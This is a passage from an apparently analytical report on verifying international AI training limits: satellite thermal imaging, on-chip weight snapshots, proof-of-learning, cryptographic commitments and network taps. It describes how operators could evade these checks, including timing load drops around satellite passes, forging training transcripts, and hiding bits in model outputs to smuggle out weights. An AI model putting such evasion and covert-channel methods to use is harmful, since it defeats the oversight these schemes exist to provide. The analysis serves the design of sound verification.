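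Archived images can show that a site was running, but not what it computed. Even an exact thermal reading would distinguish training from inference no better than a monthly electricity bill does, and satellites pass far too rarely to record how power use rises and falls during training.

### How many images fall within a 29-day run

Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each pass over a site every 16 days, and their orbits are staggered, so one of them passes every eight days. A 29-day run therefore includes three or four of their regular daytime passes. If clouds hide the site half the time, independently on each pass, inspectors have a 91% chance of at least one clear image. If clouds hide it 80% of the time, the chance is 55%. But cloudy weather often lasts for weeks, so inspectors may have no clear image of a run in a rainy season.

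Shorter runs are much harder to detect. A 3-day run on a million accelerators has a 38% chance of including a Landsat pass and a 19% chance of including a cloud-free one. A seven-hour run of 10^24 FLOP could begin and end between two morning passes. MODIS images the site by day and by night, but each of its 1 km pixels covers a hundred times the area of a Landsat pixel, so the change from idling to training would warm a MODIS pixel by less than 0.01 °C.

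One clear image may be enough to contradict a claim that the site was switched off, but detecting a change from inference to training takes many more. If clouds block half the passes, a 90-day quarter would yield about two clear Landsat images during the training run and four outside it. Even if weather and sensor errors amount to only 1 °C per image, the difference between the average temperatures during and outside the run would have an error of about 0.9 °C, five times the warming expected at a moderately busy site.

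An operator can also predict when a satellite will pass and reduce the load at that time. To avoid Landsat alone, the operator could pause for an hour every eight days, which would take up only 0.5% of the run's time. It would be much harder to avoid every commercial satellite, particularly those that can point their cameras at the site on request.

### Underground, underwater and disguised sites

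An operator could instead train at a site that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Those results may not hold when an operator is trying to hide a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could build one underground or pump its heat into a large body of water.

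In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same size as the reference facility. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares and drawing 150 to 200 MW.

They estimated the warming by dividing the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

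ΔT = Q / (c × v × w × h)

Here Q is the heat released per second, c the heat that a cubic meter of water absorbs per degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and h the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 MW, a width of 100 m and a mixing depth of 10 m, a current of 0.17 m/s limits the warming to 0.3 °C. That is no larger than natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In calm fresh water, such as a lake, a 150 MW cluster would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a state would have reason to avoid sheltered places.

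HotSat-2's sharper images would not solve this problem. Measuring sea temperature accurately requires two infrared bands that together correct for water vapor in the air, and HotSat-2 records a different part of the infrared. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect the pods either.

Satellites are more likely to detect the site while the state is building it. Teague and colleagues estimate that only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and image the shipyards that could build the pods. This would not help if the cable was already in place when the agreement began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

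Maintenance might also expose the site. Meta's training of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 interruptions a day. An operator would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment.

Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than converted mines or ordinary-looking industrial buildings, where technicians can reach the machines and trucks can deliver equipment without attracting attention. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running because they must release their heat, but heat from other industry can mask it. A 1,000 MW thermal power station releases about 1,500 MW of waste heat, and the reference facility next door would add only 9% to that.

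Even a known site can look idle in thermal images if the operator sends most of its heat to a district-heating network in winter, because the outdoor coolers then release little heat. The network would have its own records of the heat it received, which inspectors could compare with the images.

If inspectors learn of a hidden site years after it was built, they can use archived images to date its construction and look for earlier signs of activity. Excavation, new roads and power lines are visible even at 10 m per pixel, although a state may have passed them off as part of a mine.

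### Who can withhold images or block the view

The inspected party cannot erase a foreign archive, but the archive's owner can refuse access. The United States can order the satellite companies it licenses to restrict collection or sales for national security reasons. In 2001, it bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan, and in March 2025 it briefly suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplies commercial images. China would therefore have little reason to rely on an archive held only by American companies, as would the United States on one held only by Chinese companies. Landsat and Sentinel-2 data are safer because they are free and anyone can keep a copy.

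A state can also obstruct satellites, for example by dazzling their sensors, or cover what they would photograph. Arms control treaties have dealt with both problems. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check compliance from outside. They also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, though this did not require them to change existing construction practices. Under START, signed in 1991, either side could ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open.

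Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI. A clause modeled on the 1972 agreements would protect only government satellites, so an AI agreement would have to name commercial ones too. It could also forbid operators from putting new roofs or screens over cooling equipment without telling the Verifier. But if it kept the exception for existing construction practices, Amazon could keep building data centers with no visible fans.

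## Weight snapshots saved by the chips themselves

Satellite images do not show what a data center computed, and the operator can delete or rewrite the checkpoints and job records that do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University, proposes that each accelerator occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is working on to memory that the chip's owner cannot change. Inspectors could read the fingerprints months later, and the owner would have to explain them.

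This was the first full proposal for training records designed for later inspection, and many newer plans contain similar elements. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include both.

### How a chip records what it is training

A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so the training software divides its weights into shards and puts one on each accelerator. Every iteration changes the shards, so each accelerator always holds a piece of the latest version of the model. In Shavit's design, the accelerator's firmware records this piece:

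1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the accelerator. If the operator could predict these moments, it could swap in false weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the shard to the server, and the owner stores it on its own drives.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard and writes it to permanent memory on the chip, where only the firmware can write. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and stops working until that server confirms receipt.

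A typical hash takes up 32 bytes. Shavit's examples use one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, five years of hashes would fit in 6 kB, so the chip never needs to overwrite old ones. The owner can still delete the shard from its drives, but then the owner can't produce the data that matches the hash when inspectors ask for it. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

The Verifier cannot tell from one shard how large the model is or how long it had been trained, so the owner must also keep a training transcript for each run. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings (including the code and the random seed) and a series of checkpoints. The owner gives the Verifier hashes of each transcript along with the snapshot hashes.

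Inspectors then choose accelerators at random. They confirm each one's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the stored hashes, and demand the transcript that explains each hash. To protect trade secrets, the owner supplies the actual data only to a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster tests the transcript and reports whether it passed. A genuine transcript shows how much data the model had processed, and inspectors can use that to calculate the FLOP.

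The owner needs transcripts for small runs too, because inspectors cannot tell whether a shard belongs to a small run or a large one just by examining it. This is a heavy burden for a company that uses most of its research computing for experiments.

Snapshots could also help inspectors distinguish training from permitted inference, which is hard to do from electricity bills or chip wear. Inference does not change a model's weights, so a snapshot from an inference server should match a finished model that the owner has declared. If the operator had disguised training as inference, the snapshot would not match any declared model.

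The main ongoing burden of snapshots is the time lost while chips are frozen. At one snapshot every ten days per accelerator, the reference facility would take 10,000 a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. In a synchronized run, all the accelerators may have to wait for the frozen one. If they do, and each accelerator copies 10 GB of weights at 50 GB per second, each pause lasts 0.2 seconds and the run slows by about 2%. With daily snapshots, it would slow by more than 20%. Snapshots every ten days would fill 100 TB of storage a day across the facility.

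Shavit does not fully resolve how the firmware would know where the weights are in memory, which varies between training programs. The firmware could save the program along with the contents of the memory supposedly used for weights, so that inspectors can later check whether the weights were there.

### How many accelerators inspectors must examine

Shavit's formula gives the number of accelerators that inspectors must examine to find at least one with a snapshot from the forbidden run:

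s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT_m)))] × (T_m/T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Accelerators to examine in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one accelerator performs in a day |
| T | Length of the run, in days |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period, in days |
| C | Accelerators that the owner has |
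| f | Average number of snapshots per accelerator per day |

The run needs at least H/(aT) accelerators, so at least a share H/(aTC) of the fleet took part. An accelerator that worked on the run throughout the monitoring period has a chance 1 − e^(−fT_m) of having saved at least one snapshot. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a randomly chosen accelerator holds evidence. The logarithms give the number of accelerators inspectors must choose to have a probability p of finding evidence. The last factor reduces the sample for longer runs, because inspectors get several chances to detect them.

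In one example, an owner with 100,000 H100s does a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days. Shavit assumes that the accelerators work at their full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The run then takes about 115,000 chip-days, which is 3.8% of the 3 million available in 30 days. At 0.1 snapshots a day, 95% of the accelerators used in the run will have saved at least one, so 3.6% of the fleet holds evidence. The formula gives a sample of 62.3 accelerators every 30 days, or about 758 a year. Shavit's table lists 771, apparently because it uses an approximation for the logarithm.

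At the reference facility's 40% utilization, the same run would occupy 2.5 times as many accelerators, so inspectors would need to examine only about 295 chips a year. Shavit's assumption of perfect efficiency is therefore cautious.

The next table keeps the other values from the example and changes the size of the run and the snapshot rate.

| Run size | 0.01 snapshots a day | 0.1 snapshots a day | 1 snapshot a day |
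|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28,000 a year | 7,630 a year | 7,250 a year |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,820 a year | 758 a year | 719 a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 266 a year | 61 a year | 58 a year |

Daily snapshots would save inspectors only about 5% of the work, because almost every accelerator involved already holds a snapshot at the lower rate. Reducing the rate to one snapshot every 100 days would roughly quadruple the work. The size of the training run affects the work much more than the snapshot rate does. To catch a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine nearly 8% of the fleet each year.

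Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't show that the run exceeded H, since the owner could have stopped training right after it. To enforce a limit strictly, inspectors have to set H at half the limit, which about doubles the sample they need.

An owner can do little to avoid detection by changing the length of the run. If the owner uses fewer accelerators for longer, inspectors have more rounds in which to find those accelerators, and the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. If the owner uses more accelerators for a shorter time, the firmware still saves the same expected number of snapshots, but across more machines.

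Snapshots are unusually good at exposing short runs. The reference facility could complete a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP in under 14 hours, too quickly for most satellites to detect. During the second half of the run, about 2,900 of the facility's 100,000 accelerators would save a snapshot. Inspectors who examined 80 accelerators months later would have a 90% chance of finding at least one snapshot.

For worldwide monitoring, Shavit considers 10 million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 examinations a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 accelerators a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of accelerators, so 50 million of them would require about 1,160 inspectors.

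### Re-running parts of the training

A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell a genuine transcript from a false one. Repeating the whole run to check would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues originally developed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it.

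During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in each interval. The Verifier later picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps from the weights saved at the start of each one, using the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. Jia and colleagues check the intervals in which the weights changed most, because they expect a forger's mistakes to show up there.

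The two results never match exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and accelerators do not always use the same order. These differences grow as training continues. When Jia and colleagues repeated the entire training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order, the new model was about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained one. When they repeated single steps, the difference was only 0.1%. Software settings that reduce the randomness lowered the figure for the entire training from 96% to 57%, but made training slower and the model less accurate. These settings did not help on a larger classifier.

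Verifiers therefore have to compare short segments and accept small differences. In Shavit's scheme, the owner's saved copy of the shard has to match the hash on the chip exactly, but the re-run only has to come close to that copy.

Short segments require frequent checkpoints. If the reference facility saves one every hour, each segment is 100,000 chip-hours of work, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators takes 100 hours to repeat it. Saving a checkpoint every five minutes reduces that to about eight hours, but the owner would have to keep 117,000 TB of checkpoints for a 29-day run of a trillion-parameter model.

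### False transcripts and better tests

Under a FLOP limit, an owner has most to gain by understating the size of a run, and could do so by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short seed. But developers now routinely continue training an existing model. In that case, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for the starting model and for any model it came from. Inspectors could then add up the computation along the whole chain.

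Early versions of proof-of-learning were easy to fool. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the most thorough attack, which some of the method's inventors helped develop. Their false transcripts passed under many different settings of the test and took a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries did. They exploited the tolerance that the Verifier needs because of hardware randomness. A forger can also influence which segments the Verifier checks if the Verifier chooses them by the size of the weight changes. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a test secure until researchers understand the training process better, though they think making developers commit to their data in advance is promising.

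A state that violates a treaty is a more dangerous forger than a model thief. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but the state has already paid it, has the genuine transcript to work from, and may be willing to spend as much again to hide the run. According to Shavit, the Verifier has one advantage, because the owner must hand over hashes of its transcript before learning how the Verifier will test it. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

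*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) was the first substantial reply to the attacks. It calculates the random seed from a hash of the entire training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data changes the whole training run. A forger cannot choose data to steer the weights toward a desired result, because it does not know what the weights will be when the model reaches that data.

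They also found that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The Verifier can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the developer says came just before it. If the model does not predict that data unusually well, it probably did not train on it. When the sample is 1% of the data, these tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments with language models of up to a billion parameters, the tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints.

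The tests are weaker against undeclared extra data, because the Verifier cannot test a model on text it does not have. Re-running the segment where data was added reveals even small additions, but the Verifier may not pick that segment. This is tolerable for a FLOP threshold, since small additions barely change the total. Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because the model generates much of its own training data as it goes, so nobody can calculate a seed from that data in advance. Reinforcement learning was a minor part of most training runs in 2023, but it is now a large part of model development.

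Two papers from 2026 improve the re-running itself. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that the training software calculates for each weight, instead of the resulting weights. It measures how much honest gradients differ between types of GPU, then rejects anything outside that range. The method caught every forgery tested, including one designed to pass it, and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments when the training settings stayed the same. Proof-of-learning and the memorization test of Choi and colleagues each missed the specially designed forgery in at least one setting. OVIG also worked with 2,000 training steps between checkpoints, which reduces storage almost 2,000-fold compared with saving every step. Verification added 14.3% to the computation.

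Su and colleagues designed this scheme for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model. The customer specifies the task beforehand, and the company loses a deposit if it cheats. Losing a deposit would not deter a state hiding a weapons project, and such a state would not let anyone else specify the task.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) shows how many segments a Verifier should re-run. If a forger invented a share x of the segments and the Verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of catching at least one invented segment is no less than 1 − (1 − x)^k. For x = 10%, checking ten segments gives a 65% chance and checking 29 gives 95%. The trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need about 121 days to re-run 29 segments from the reference facility if checkpoints were saved hourly, or ten days if they were saved every five minutes.

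They also tried to spot invented segments from summary statistics, without re-running anything, and did hardly better than chance. They used models with at most 500,000 parameters and did not test forgeries designed to survive re-running. Their protocol does not check that the segments lead to the model the developer submits, so a forger could submit a genuine record of a different run. Shavit's snapshots guard against this because the transcript has to account for a weight shard that was in a particular chip's memory.

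*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that automates the record-keeping by running training jobs and signing hashes of the data, settings and finished model. The prototype handles only small classification and regression tasks. Under a treaty, such software would also have to run on the inspected party's servers, so inspectors would still need some way to trust the hardware.

### Conditions for trusting the snapshots

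Snapshots can reveal a run only if the firmware was on the accelerators before the run began. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the necessary security features. According to Ansari, however, the H100 has secure boot and secret keys built in at the factory, and can prove to outsiders which firmware it is running. NVIDIA might therefore be able to add snapshots through an update. An owner could delay the update until just before an inspection, so the accelerators would have to report the update when it happened and block any return to older versions.

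Nobody appears to have built this firmware. In April 2026, Ansari placed Shavit's scheme and proof-of-learning in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also notes that the H100's protected mode, which shields a computation even from the machine's owner, did not yet support jobs that use several accelerators.

Some accelerators run climate models or other scientific work, so they can't save useful snapshots, and the firmware has no simple way to recognize neural network training. Ansari cites a classifier that identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators trying to fool them. Until that problem is solved, Shavit would exempt some accelerators from saving snapshots. If the reference facility exempted 10%, the operator could use those 10,000 accelerators to complete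 a 10^24 FLOP run in about three days and a 10^26 FLOP run in 289 days. A low threshold would therefore be unenforceable, but very large runs on the exempt accelerators would still be slow.

Because a well-resourced owner can defeat the firmware checks, the scheme relies on inspectors noticing the damage afterwards, helped by tamper-evident packaging. The owner would have to alter nearly every accelerator in the run, so inspectors could miss half of the altered ones they examine and still succeed by doubling the sample. A larger sample does not help if the tampering leaves no visible marks. For example, an owner might work out a chip's secret key from its power use and then sign false records.

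Inspectors also need a complete list of accelerators to sample from. Shavit would have an international group of governments count them at the factory and record each change of owner. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, which makes the count easier. A state with a secret factory, or with a stockpile hidden before the count began, would escape the system. Shavit would investigate only large losses of accelerators, but inspectors should examine every accelerator reported broken, since an owner could falsely report incriminating ones.

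Finally, the chipmaker must not help the owner cheat by signing firmware that skips snapshots on command. As with signed usage counters, this risk is greatest between rival states. Shavit recommends that chipmakers publish the designs of their security circuits, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have agreed to use one such open design. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips they receive match it. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its published design still needs research. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent, and that a software update cannot repair a chip sabotaged during design or manufacture.

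Some designs keep the verification equipment outside the accelerator so that inspectors don't have to rely on the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues describe one that inspectors could add to existing data centers. Power sensors estimate how much computation the site performed, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work to check that the declared work accounts for the total. Cankaya and colleagues describe network taps that don't need a processor both sides trust, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Either system could be ready sooner than a new generation of chips, but neither captures the weights inside an accelerator during a secret run.

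## Cryptographic commitments lodged between visits

Nobody has yet built accelerators that record their own training, but an operator can already make its ordinary records much harder to rewrite. Every hour or day, it sends the Verifier a short fingerprint of the latest records and keeps the records themselves. When inspectors ask for some of those records months later, they can use the fingerprints to check that nobody has changed them since.

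### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A commitment is a value, usually a hash, that the operator computes from a record and gives to the Verifier before revealing the record. It is binding if the operator cannot later produce a different record that matches the value, and hiding if the Verifier cannot work out the record from the value.

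A plain hash hides a record only if the Verifier cannot guess its contents, and job records are easy to guess. If a job could start in any of 1,440 minutes, use 1 to 12,500 machines and belong to any of 1,000 users, there are 18 billion possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues put the speed of a specialized hashing chip at 200 trillion hashes per second, so one chip could try every possibility in less than a thousandth of a second. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and to reveal that number only together with the record.

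### Reducing a day's records to 32 bytes

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of any number of records into a single hash, the root. If a small site's scheduler records eight jobs in a day, for example, the operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash each record with its random number | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
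| Hash neighboring pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Hash those results in pairs | h1234, h5678 |
| Hash the last two together | The root |

That evening, the operator sends the Verifier the 32-byte root. Three months later, inspectors ask about job 6. The operator hands over the record ("64 accelerators, inference, 09:10 to 17:40"), its random number and three of the hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The inspectors then repeat part of the calculation:

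1. They hash the record with its random number to get h6.
2. They hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. They hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. They hash h1234 and h5678 together and compare the result with the root they already hold.

If the two match, the record of job 6 was in that day's tree exactly as the operator now presents it. If the operator had changed 17:40 to 16:40, h6 and every hash calculated from it would differ. The inspectors learn nothing about the other seven jobs. For a million records, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

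An operator could still put two versions of job 6 into the same tree and later reveal whichever suits it. Inspectors should therefore sometimes ask for all of a day's records and rebuild the whole tree. This also confirms that the operator is not holding back any record it lodged.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records the actions of AI agents in batches, using Merkle trees. It calculates each published root from the current tree and the previous published root, so removing a whole batch breaks the chain. In tests, the system caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. It added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per entry, which is negligible for a scheduler that records a few thousand jobs a day.

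### Proving when a record existed

A root is of little use in a dispute if the two sides disagree about when the operator sent it. To prevent this, an independent timestamping authority can add the current time to the root and sign both with a secret key. This trusted timestamp proves that the record existed by then, although the record may be older. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes a related method, in which a digital notary places documents in a chain of hashes to prove the order in which they arrived.

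Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, for $2.30 per 1,000 roots. They consider this worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. Treaty parties can agree on one, so using timestamping authorities in several countries would probably be simpler.

### Logs that destroy their own keys

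The operator's administrators can still change the records between one lodging and the next. Logging software can make this harder by destroying its keys as it uses them. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) summarizes a scheme published by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999. The software starts with a secret key and calculates each new key from the last, using a function that nobody can reverse. It uses the current key to compute a tag (a keyed checksum) for the latest log entry, and then erases that key.

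An intruder who breaks in after 500 entries finds only the newest key and cannot work out the earlier ones from it, so they cannot alter those entries and re-sign them. An auditor who kept a copy of the first key can recalculate the rest and check every tag, although checking one late entry means recalculating all the keys before it.

Such logs are append-only, so people can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. Removing entries from the end is harder to prevent, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out. In some systems, an intruder can delete the latest entries and put back an older tag that matches the remaining ones. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, prevent this by encrypting the stored tags. They also found that existing systems lost 31% to 98% of their entries under heavy load, a loss that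 inspectors could mistake for tampering. Their own system lost almost none.

All these schemes assume that the machine writes the entries before the attacker takes it over. An operator that plans to cheat controls the machine from the start and can copy the first key before the software erases it. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a separate hardware module that destroys a piece of its key for every entry, while a full copy of the key stays in safe storage for later checks. If the Verifier supplied and sealed the module, the operator could not easily re-sign old entries, but the operator would still choose which entries to send to the module.

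### What a lodged record proves

Commitments stop an operator from rewriting a history after lodging it, but the history may still be false or incomplete. A false record still has a valid hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their system protects the entries it receives but cannot show that it received every entry.

The commitments do force a dishonest operator to lie earlier. Without them, it can wait until inspectors ask about a particular month and then rewrite that month's records. If it has to lodge roots, it must invent the false records at the time, before it knows which ones inspectors will check. Su and colleagues require this order in their scheme for checking training.

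The lodging interval determines how much time the operator has for invention.

| Operator lodges a root every | Longest time to invent a record | Computation the reference facility can do in that time | Roots lodged during a 29-day run | Size of a year's roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 696 | 280 kB |
| Day | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 | 12 kB |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10^26 FLOP | 0 or 1 | 0.4 kB |

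With monthly lodging, an operator can finish the 29-day run and then write false records for the whole month, knowing which machines failed and when. With daily lodging, it can do the same for a seven-hour run of 10^24 FLOP and have up to 17 hours to write the records. With hourly lodging, it has to lodge six or seven false accounts during that run. If a machine fails in the fourth hour, the operator can no longer change its account of the third.

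Hourly roots are so small that the Verifier has little reason to accept a longer interval. They also make unannounced visits more useful, because the operator can change only the last hour's records when inspectors arrive.

A short interval between commitments does not stop an operator that has planned how to falsify its records. A state could write a program that invents plausible inference jobs and lodges them every hour. Inspectors would then have to examine randomly chosen records in depth, for example by re-running the declared work. They should weight the selection by chip-hours, because a forbidden run could be one entry among thousands.

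The seven-hour run uses 0.32% of the reference facility's chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, so inspectors would need about 930 random checks for a 95% chance of picking a chip-hour from that run. The 10^26 FLOP run uses 32%, so eight checks would be enough. In both cases, inspectors must also be able to tell that the record they pick is false.

### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

It is harder to invent records if a device that the operator does not control makes the commitments from real activity. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 are the most detailed design of this kind. They work as follows:

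1. The device sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, and all traffic in both directions passes through it.
2. It overwrites parts of each packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers, with random values. Neither side may choose these values, so each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two.
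3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The Verifier later selects some of the hashes. The operator sends the original data to a closed facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the result matches.

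Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, and most of their figures are estimates. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that 100,000 accelerators serving customers at full speed would send about 320,000 megabits per second. Other researchers' hardware has cleaned up packet headers at 100,000 megabits per second, so several devices running in parallel might handle that traffic.

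The largest remaining gap is in the models' answers. Re-runs have to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. The reference facility has half as many accelerators and would need about nine days for the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model. Inference software that always gives identical results could close most of this gap, and DeepSeek has released such software. An operator could also send data by faking hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day.

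The taps would record little of a training run whose results stay inside the data center, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to rule out such a run. If the operator declares half the accelerators idle, inspectors cannot use the hashes to disprove that claim.

### An auditing room inside the data center

Cankaya's 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a complete inspection system based on such taps. The closed facility is inside the data center, so confidential data never leaves the site. At least three small clusters examine the same data there: one trusted by the operator, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

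The operator also keeps a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes covers. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different result from the original, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides must investigate. An optional test fills the machines' memory with random data and requires pieces of it to be returned within a time limit, to show that there was no room for a hidden job.

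The Verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, as long as the operator is still required to keep them. An operator that lies today therefore has to fool methods that do not exist yet. This is an advantage over live monitoring, where inspectors have only one chance to interpret what they see.

One reader of the draft objected that exact re-runs would force operators to freeze all their software, which would drive serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that inference software normally gives identical results under identical conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Monitoring training would also need either a much larger monitored area or taps on far faster internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. The design would therefore not help much at first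 with an agreement that limits training.

The same reader warned that an operator could keep its cheating within the normal range of false alarms until the Verifier learned to ignore them. The draft has no settled procedure for telling a fault from a violation, so this objection remains unanswered. Another reader noted that the system covers only data centers the Verifier knows about. Cankaya agreed and treats finding the others as a separate problem.

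### Keeping the records behind the hashes

A root is useless once the operator has lost the records it commits to, so an agreement that requires commitments must also require operators to keep the underlying data. Storing job records is easy, because 10,000 jobs a day at 2 kB each come to about 7 GB a year.

Network traffic takes far more room. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have to store up to 1,260,000 TB a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard disks. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The Verifier would need another 200,000 TB if the device hashed every packet separately, or 2,000 TB if it hashed them in groups of 100. These are upper limits, because the estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of overhead.

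Checkpoints are the hardest records to keep. SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, reduces how much checkpoint data the developer must store. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the developer combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and lodges the root. A random draw then selects the segments that the Verifier will re-run. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. In experiments with small models, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint.

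Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so an agreement would have to use a fixed period instead of an epoch. If the 29-day run of a trillion-parameter model saved a 14 TB checkpoint every five minutes, a day's checkpoints would take up about 4,000 TB. Keeping two checkpoints for each of 29 selected segments would add about 800 TB. The total is about 4% of the 117,000 TB needed to keep every checkpoint from the run.

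The developer must not be able to tell when checking is over. If the Verifier announces a fixed number of draws one epoch at a time, the developer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run, and can safely fabricate it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the developer cannot predict later draws from earlier ones. They have not yet implemented the ledger that would hold the roots. Once the unselected checkpoints are deleted, inspectors who become suspicious a year later can examine only the selected segments.

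*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by checking during training. For every training step, its software adds a signed entry to a chain, with fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the data. It immediately repeats a random sample of steps, 1% in the main tests. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. But the signing program runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want others to trust their results, but not for a state that wants to hide a run, which could also leave the program switched off.

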